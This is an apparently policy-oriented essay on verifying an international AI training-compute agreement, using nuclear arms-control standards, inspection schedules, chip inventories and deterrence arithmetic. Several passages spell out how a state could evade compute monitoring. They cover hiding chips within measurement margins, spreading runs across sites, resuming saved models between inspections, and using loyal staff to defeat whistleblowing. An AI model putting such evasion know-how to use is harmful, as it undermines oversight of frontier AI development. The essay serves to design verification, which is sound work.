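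Who should pay the inspectors is another unsettled question. Anthropic also pays for evaluation by the consulting company Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledges there that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. The annotated treaty would fund its agency through compulsory contributions from member states, based on the scale the UN uses. No single host could then cut off the inspectors' pay, although a large contributor could still withhold its share.

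### Starting with people and handing over to devices

States can change the mix of inspectors and devices over time. They could begin with a limited system and expand it, as Baker recommends in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*. Scher and colleagues similarly propose starting with inspectors beside the chips while members develop tamper-resistant mechanisms to go inside the chips. Better mechanisms would allow more uses of the chips and require fewer inspections, which gives the host a reason to help develop the mechanisms.

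| Task | People at first | Devices that could take over | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming that chips stay in place | Resident inspectors, counts | Location attestation | Random checks of chips and keys |
| Checking what chips do | Reading code; switching off chips whose use nobody can verify | Network taps, power sensors, on-chip monitoring | Inspecting enclosures, investigating alarms |
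| Checking training records | Supervised reading | Re-running in an isolated system | Confirming that the records cover every chip |
| Finding undeclared sites | Interviews, challenge inspections | None that works alone | Nearly all of it |

Devices could take over from inspectors one task at a time. Engineers would first run a new device alongside the inspectors and compare the results. They would then stage violations without telling the device's operators. If they staged 300 and the device caught them all, the two sides could be about 95% confident that it missed fewer than 1% of violations of the same kind. These tests would not cover evasion methods the testers never thought of, so both governments should also let their best laboratories attack the device before they withdraw any inspectors.

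Later tools can replace earlier ones in the same way. For example, zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the isolated computers described in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. States can make such changes cheaper by preparing now. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, early research and government policy could reduce both the cost and the security concerns of future agreements.

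The agreement also needs a way to change its procedures faster than states can renegotiate a treaty. Under the annotated draft, the head of the agency could change the limits on training or cluster size immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would expire after 30 days unless the council approved it. The same rule could apply to monitoring devices. If researchers found a flaw in a sensor, the agency could send inspectors back that day, and the council could decide later whether they should stay.

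For inspectors to serve as a backup to monitoring devices, the right to send them has to remain in force after they leave. A host used to unobtrusive devices may resist the inspectors' return, especially during a crisis, when a flaw in the devices would matter most. The parties could keep the right in use through occasional visits, and keep enough trained inspectors on the payroll to replace a failed device. That would reduce the savings from automation, but otherwise the parties would have to recruit and vet new staff after a device failed, while the chips ran unobserved.

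## When does access give adequate assurance?

Inspectors can't make a government completely certain that its rival is complying, however broad their rights. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible and says it aims for "credible assurances" instead. States that sign an AI agreement would have to decide what counts as credible. Arms control offers two well-developed standards, one American and one from the IAEA.

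### Finding a serious violation in time

In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and offset the danger. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the Reagan administration thought this too weak, because the United States could be harmed politically if the Soviet Union broke even minor rules at will. Its standard, "effective verification", therefore also covered lesser violations. The two standards were much alike in practice. When Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to the administration, testified for the INF Treaty in 1988, he claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that Moscow could not deploy a meaningful force unnoticed.

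The IAEA expresses a similar idea in numbers. Cochran (2005) explains in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that an advisory group proposed four values in 1977 as guidelines for planning inspections. One is the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could make one bomb. Another is the detection time, which is the longest acceptable delay between a diversion and its discovery. The other two are the chances of detecting a diversion and of raising a false alarm.

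The detection time should roughly match the conversion time, which is how long a state needs to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The agency assumes the state has already built the necessary workshops and tested everything else. It estimates a conversion time of seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal. Cochran finds this reasonable, since Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

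Yet the agency's goal for detecting the loss of such material is one month. Cochran objects that a state could finish the parts within that month, and that even a month is too short for diplomats to stop the program. He adds that limited resources and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals require.

### What the standards would mean for AI

For a cap on training, the significant quantity would be the computation a forbidden run needs, which is about 6.9 million H100 chip-hours for 10^25 operations. The conversion time would be the length of the run. As in the nuclear case, the verifier should assume the state has prepared everything beforehand, including the data and code.

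| | Plutonium | Training run of 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | 8 kilograms | 6.9 million H100 chip-hours |
| Conversion time | 7 to 10 days, starting from metal | 3 days on 100,000 chips; 29 days on 10,000 |
| Detection time | One month | Less than the length of the run, to leave time for a response |

Missing the deadline could be worse with AI than with nuclear weapons, because the parts for one bomb make only one bomb, while a state can copy a finished model as often as it likes. Daley writes that a regime provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a training run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

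A significant quantity for AI would also be harder to keep up to date. Cochran thinks the IAEA's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high, but the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly. As better algorithms reduce the computing a model needs, a verifier that kept looking only for training runs of 10^25 operations would start to miss equally capable models.

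### Who decides how much doubt is acceptable?

Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley argues that evidence can narrow the question of when assurance is adequate but cannot answer it. Tests can establish the smallest explosion an instrument detects, what evasion would cost and how often false alarms occur. Politicians then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, as they did in 1963 when they argued over whether to allow three or seven inspections.

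Opponents and supporters of a nuclear test ban used the same science to argue about whether a country could hide a test by muffling the explosion in a large underground cavity. Opponents assumed the geology and engineering that would most help a cheater. Supporters emphasized how hard the cavity would be to build and what would happen to a government that was caught. Neither side's standard of proof followed from the science alone.

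American practice reflects this division of labor. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, notes that "monitoring" generally means gathering information, while "verification" means a political judgment about compliance. That judgment can change without any change in the instruments. In 2002 the Bush administration saw no need for detailed verification in the Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads because it believed Russia planned to make the cuts anyway. The treaty didn't define the warheads it limited, so neither side could check the other's count.

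According to the preface to a 1985 book by Krass, disputes about verification often conceal disputes about whether arms control is desirable at all. A government can guard against this by asking critics of a verification regime which violation they fear, how likely the regime is to catch it, and what probability of detection would satisfy them. A critic who would accept nothing below 100% is really objecting to any agreement.

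### Conditions for adequate assurance

If two governments adopt the American standard and want to detect a significant violation in time to respond, they need a nearly complete inventory of AI chips. The time between checks must be shorter than the time needed to complete a violation, and unexplained chip-hours must total less than a violation requires. A host could defeat all of this by refusing access, so the agreement has to treat refusal as a breach. Because every method can fail, the verifier needs several that are unlikely to fail together. Early detection is useful only if the governments have agreed beforehand how to respond.

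### A nearly complete inventory

Whether a chip register is "nearly complete" has to be judged by the number of chips missing rather than the percentage. About 800 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in a year. That is 0.004% of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips, and no register is likely to be that accurate soon. Under a cap of 10^26 operations, the verifier could tolerate ten times as many missing chips.

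Today's methods fall well short of the stricter requirement. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that a verifier could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Such a site could complete a run of 10^25 operations in 3 to 29 days, or 10^26 operations in 29 to 290 days. This condition therefore fails for the lower cap if a state hides its chips carefully. For the higher cap, it holds only if other evidence rules out the largest sites or exposes them within months.

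Inventories can become more reliable with time. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START I, American officials did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviets had already built, and worried that they might hide some. After 15 years of counting, the Congressional Research Service reports, American officials worried much less. Any missiles hidden before the treaty would have been old and probably poorly maintained. AI chips also age, but better algorithms make them more useful in the meantime. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a hidden cluster that needs 12 months to train a model now could train an equally capable one in four months next year.

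### Checks that come faster than a violation

The time available for detection depends on how much of a site's computing is unexplained. The table assumes a declared site with 100,000 H100s. Its last column shows the average interval between surprise visits that would give inspectors a 95% chance of arriving at least once during a run of 10^25 operations. This interval is about a third of the run's length.

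| Unexplained share of chip-hours | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | Average gap between visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 1 day |
| 10% | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 10 days |
| 1% | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 3 months |

For a cap of 10^25, surprise visits about every three months would be enough if the operator can explain 99% of the chip-hours, but inspectors would have to come about every ten days if it can explain only 90%. Quarterly visits on fixed dates would not help, since the operator could start a 29-day run as soon as the inspectors left and finish it before they returned. Even with random quarterly visits, inspectors would have little more than a one-in-four chance of arriving during the run.

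These figures still overstate the value of occasional visits because they leave no time for a response. If the governments need two weeks to agree on what to do, inspectors must discover a 29-day run within the first 15 days, which means visiting every five days on average. They must also recognize the run when they arrive. They might find evidence of it in sealed logs at a later visit, but the model would already be trained.

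Visits can therefore be enough at sites where other measures account for nearly all the computing, such as those with switched-off chips or tight limits on communication. Elsewhere, a cap of 10^25 or less requires permanent monitoring, which people will have to do until engineers have proven devices for it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work beside the staff of laboratories and data centers, question them, examine the hardware and see digital records. The article argues that this would make it extremely difficult to carry out an unapproved training run unnoticed. That is plausible if inspectors can compare the records with what the chips are doing, but not if they can only watch the racks.

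Even resident inspectors may not be able to stop a forbidden run in time if the host uses a whole site for it. A site with 100,000 chips would need only three days to perform 10^25 operations and seven hours to perform 10^24. No international council could deliberate in seven hours, so the inspectors would need authority to demand an immediate shutdown, or equipment that limits the chips automatically.

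Baker and colleagues estimate that for most methods, checking often enough to detect violations several times faster costs about that many times as much. They add that there is little point in saving a few hours if clarification and political decisions will take days. The governments could therefore gain more by shortening their own procedures than by paying for faster checks.

### Few unexplained chip-hours

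Over a 90-day quarter, a site with 100,000 chips supplies 216 million chip-hours, and a training run of 10^25 operations would need 3.2% of them. A verifier that can explain all but 3% of a quarter's chip-hours still cannot rule out such a run, because an operator can save a half-finished model and continue training it later. Over a year, the same run would take only 0.8% of the site's chip-hours, or 0.08% if the operator could spread the work over ten such sites. Compute accounting must therefore add up unexplained chip-hours across sites and over long periods instead of starting over at each inspection.

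The available methods are not that precise. Even under their tightest conditions, Kimpson and colleagues reached a margin of 5.9% for power readings. At a site with 100,000 chips, the computing that fits within that margin would be enough to complete a run of 10^25 operations in about seven weeks.

Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Cochran estimates the measurement uncertainty at 0.5 to 1% of what passes through such a plant. At a pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, this is half a bomb's worth to one bomb's worth of plutonium annually. A commercial plant can be ten times larger, and Cochran calculates that a state could take a bomb's worth from a plant that size in about a month without detection. Adding chips to a data center creates the same problem, because more computation can go undetected within the same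 percentage error.

The IAEA's definition of diversion is a useful model for handling these gaps. Under its standard agreements, diversion includes removing material from peaceful use "for purposes unknown", so inspectors don't have to prove that a state is making a bomb. An AI agreement could likewise count too many unexplained chip-hours as a violation in itself. The operator would then have to account for the time, which would give it a reason to keep better records.

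Even a small unexplained share of chips may support more training than its size suggests, because most of the computation in reinforcement learning only runs the model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* imagines a developer doing that part on the 95% of its chips that are under verification and using the other 5% covertly. The visible work might pass as ordinary use of a model. The times in the table assume that the unexplained chips do all the work, so they overstate how long this kind of training would take.

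### Refusal as a breach

Even an honest state may refuse inspectors, as Iraq did, so an agreement has to specify how to treat a refusal. Baker and colleagues suggest two options. The other parties could presume that a state that refuses is hiding a violation, or the agreement could make the refusal itself a procedural violation. The second is easier to defend because nobody has to guess the state's motives.

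The penalty for delaying access must also outweigh what the host gains from the delay. If a state could keep inspectors out for a month and face only a formal protest, it could finish a 29-day run before letting them in. At a declared site, the obvious remedy is to switch off the disputed chips until inspectors have seen them, as the MIRI draft treaty would require. That doesn't work at a suspected secret site, because the verifier can't confirm that unseen chips are off. Refusing access there would have to trigger a penalty elsewhere, such as a pause at the state's declared data centers.

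### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could cover everything the verifier has to establish, from the accuracy of declarations to the absence of hidden clusters.

| Layer | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | A flaw in the chip, or a backdoor added by its maker |
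| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Forbidden work disguised as declared work |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signs, combined with re-running | Hidden work within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from employees | A small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Contradictions between people or with the records | A small, well-rehearsed team |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, access to computers | Strong counterintelligence; a small, loyal team |

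If verification methods are independent, several mediocre ones can make a good regime. Suppose three methods have a 50%, a 40% and a 30% chance of detecting a violation. The chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%, so together they have a 79% chance of catching it. Six independent methods with a 30% chance each would reach 88%.

A single cover-up can remove this advantage. Suppose the three methods are whistleblowers, interviews and human spies, which all depend on somebody in the project talking. If the state picks staff who won't talk, all three fail. In the worst case, the two weaker methods catch only violations that the strongest would have caught anyway, so the combined chance of detection is 50% instead of 79%.

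This is a serious problem for an early regime, which would depend mostly on people because the technical layers are not yet secure. Such a regime should therefore combine human sources with physical counts, seals and factory records. Those checks could reveal missing chips even if loyal employees say nothing, and an employee could still report a fake chip that passes inspection.

The technical layers can also share weaknesses. Taps and sensors monitor only the clusters they are attached to. To find hidden chips, Baker and colleagues would supplement both layers by tracking chips from the factory or using tamper-proof servers that block forbidden work. If both layers relied on the same factory records, forging those records would defeat both.

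Evading one method sometimes makes another more effective. A state might put a data center under water to hide it from satellites, but few companies have experience building one, and their employees could report the project. For this reason, Baker and colleagues also find a use for 15 weaker methods, including financial audits, checks of building plans and simple plausibility tests. A plausibility test would, for example, cast doubt on an AI company's claim to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather forecasts.

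### False alarms

Adding methods also adds false alarms. If six independent methods each have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about an honest state in a round of checks, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them will.

Because most sites will be compliant, most alarms may be false even when the checks are good. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 sites, ten of which hide a violation, with a method that detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites. They will get about nine correct alarms and 50 false ones. If they then check the flagged sites with a second, independent method that has the same error rates, about eight correct alarms and two or three false ones will remain. The second check makes an accusation much more reliable, but it takes time and misses about one of the violations that the first check caught.

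Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps for resolving such ambiguous findings. The verifier first asks for clarification, a step that permanent commissions of experts from both sides have helped with in the past. If doubts remain, it concentrates its inspectors and tests on the suspicious site or activity. The IAEA commonly responds to some ambiguities by remeasuring a facility's whole inventory, which is slow and expensive but gives operators a reason to keep good records. Next, the verifier could ask for more intrusive access, such as permission for inspectors to read code. In extreme cases, it could demand that the host switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.

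Such a pause would cost little compared with the chips themselves. A week without 100,000 H100s would cost about $34 million at $2 per chip-hour, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use, while the chips cost $3 billion at $30,000 each. The governments could agree to compensate an operator whose site proved clean, which would make hosts less reluctant to accept a pause and verifiers less tempted to demand one without good reason.

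### A response agreed in advance

The end of the INF Treaty shows how long a dispute can last without an agreed response. The Congressional Research Service's paper on Russian compliance reports that the United States began raising concerns in 2013 and that Russia repeatedly denied a violation. The United States called a meeting of the treaty's compliance commission in October 2016 and publicly identified the disputed missile in late 2017. Meanwhile, Russia deployed several battalions of the missile. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, about six years after it first complained.

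The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that the end of inspections in 2001 left the INF Treaty vulnerable. But by 2013 the United States already suspected a violation, and it lacked a way to make Russia stop. A similar dispute over a forbidden training run would be pointless after the first month.

Daley therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. He suggests a fast procedure for challenges, with penalties that increase from closer inspection to the loss of access to each other's markets. For a run that could finish in 29 days, the agreement might allow two days for an explanation and five for an investigation. The host would then have to switch off the suspect chips unless inspectors had cleared them. The deadlines would have to be shorter for larger sites.

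A fixed schedule can't guarantee that governments will act. During the Cold War, many American analysts believed that Washington would lack the power or the will to respond even if it detected Soviet violations, and some opposed treaties for that reason. With automatic steps, the host would at least have to break the agreement openly to keep its chips running, and the other side could no longer avoid a decision by asking for more evidence.

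### Can imperfect detection deter?

A regime may succeed without catching every violation if the risk of discovery deters states from cheating. Suppose a state gains if its cheating goes undetected and loses if it is caught. With a 50% chance of detection, cheating is worthwhile on average only if the gain is larger than the loss. At 79%, the gain has to be almost four times as large as the loss, and at 95%, 19 times. The need for concealment also makes cheating less attractive, because a state may have to build special facilities and accept slower or less reliable training. The IAEA considers deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", so these ratios are illustrations, not predictions of what a government would do.

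A state that has to cheat repeatedly is more likely to be caught. If a lasting lead required five secret runs, and the verifier had an independent 50% chance of catching each one, the state would have about a 3% chance of completing all five unnoticed. The real chance would probably be higher, since a hiding place that worked once may well work again.

Critics of arms control doubt that deterrence works this well. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, from the 1980s, argued that the United States had not deterred Soviet violations and that many were militarily significant, including a new missile and a large radar. But the United States had detected these violations, so they suggest a weak response more than weak monitoring. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) objects instead that a treaty states can't verify may create false confidence, leading them to neglect other defenses,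 and may even tempt a state to cheat because nobody would notice.

Deterrence is hardest when a technology would give its first owner a permanent, decisive advantage. The gain from cheating would outweigh almost any penalty, and the loser might be unable to impose one. Even a 95% chance of detection could seem too low to a government that believed an undetected violation would mean its permanent defeat. Daley concedes that the leader would also have no reason even to warn its rival of its training runs.

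However, refusing an agreement leaves the rival free to pursue a decisive lead openly with all its chips. Adequate assurance depends on whether a violator could gain that lead before the other side noticed and caught up. If one secret run of 10^25 operations would be enough, no regime available today gives adequate assurance, because inspectors can't rule out a hidden site large enough to complete it within a month. If a decisive lead would take many large runs and months of experiments with the results, the violator would need far more chips and people for much longer, and imperfect detection could be adequate.

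Governments can also make an undetected violation less valuable. The American standard has always been based on the assumption that the United States could offset the threat from a violation once it discovered one. A state that complied with an AI agreement could preserve that ability by keeping its chips in working order, its research staff together and its defenses against AI attacks up to date, so that a cheater's lead would be short. But its rival would see these preparations as a way to break out of the agreement quickly, and would want inspectors to monitor them too.
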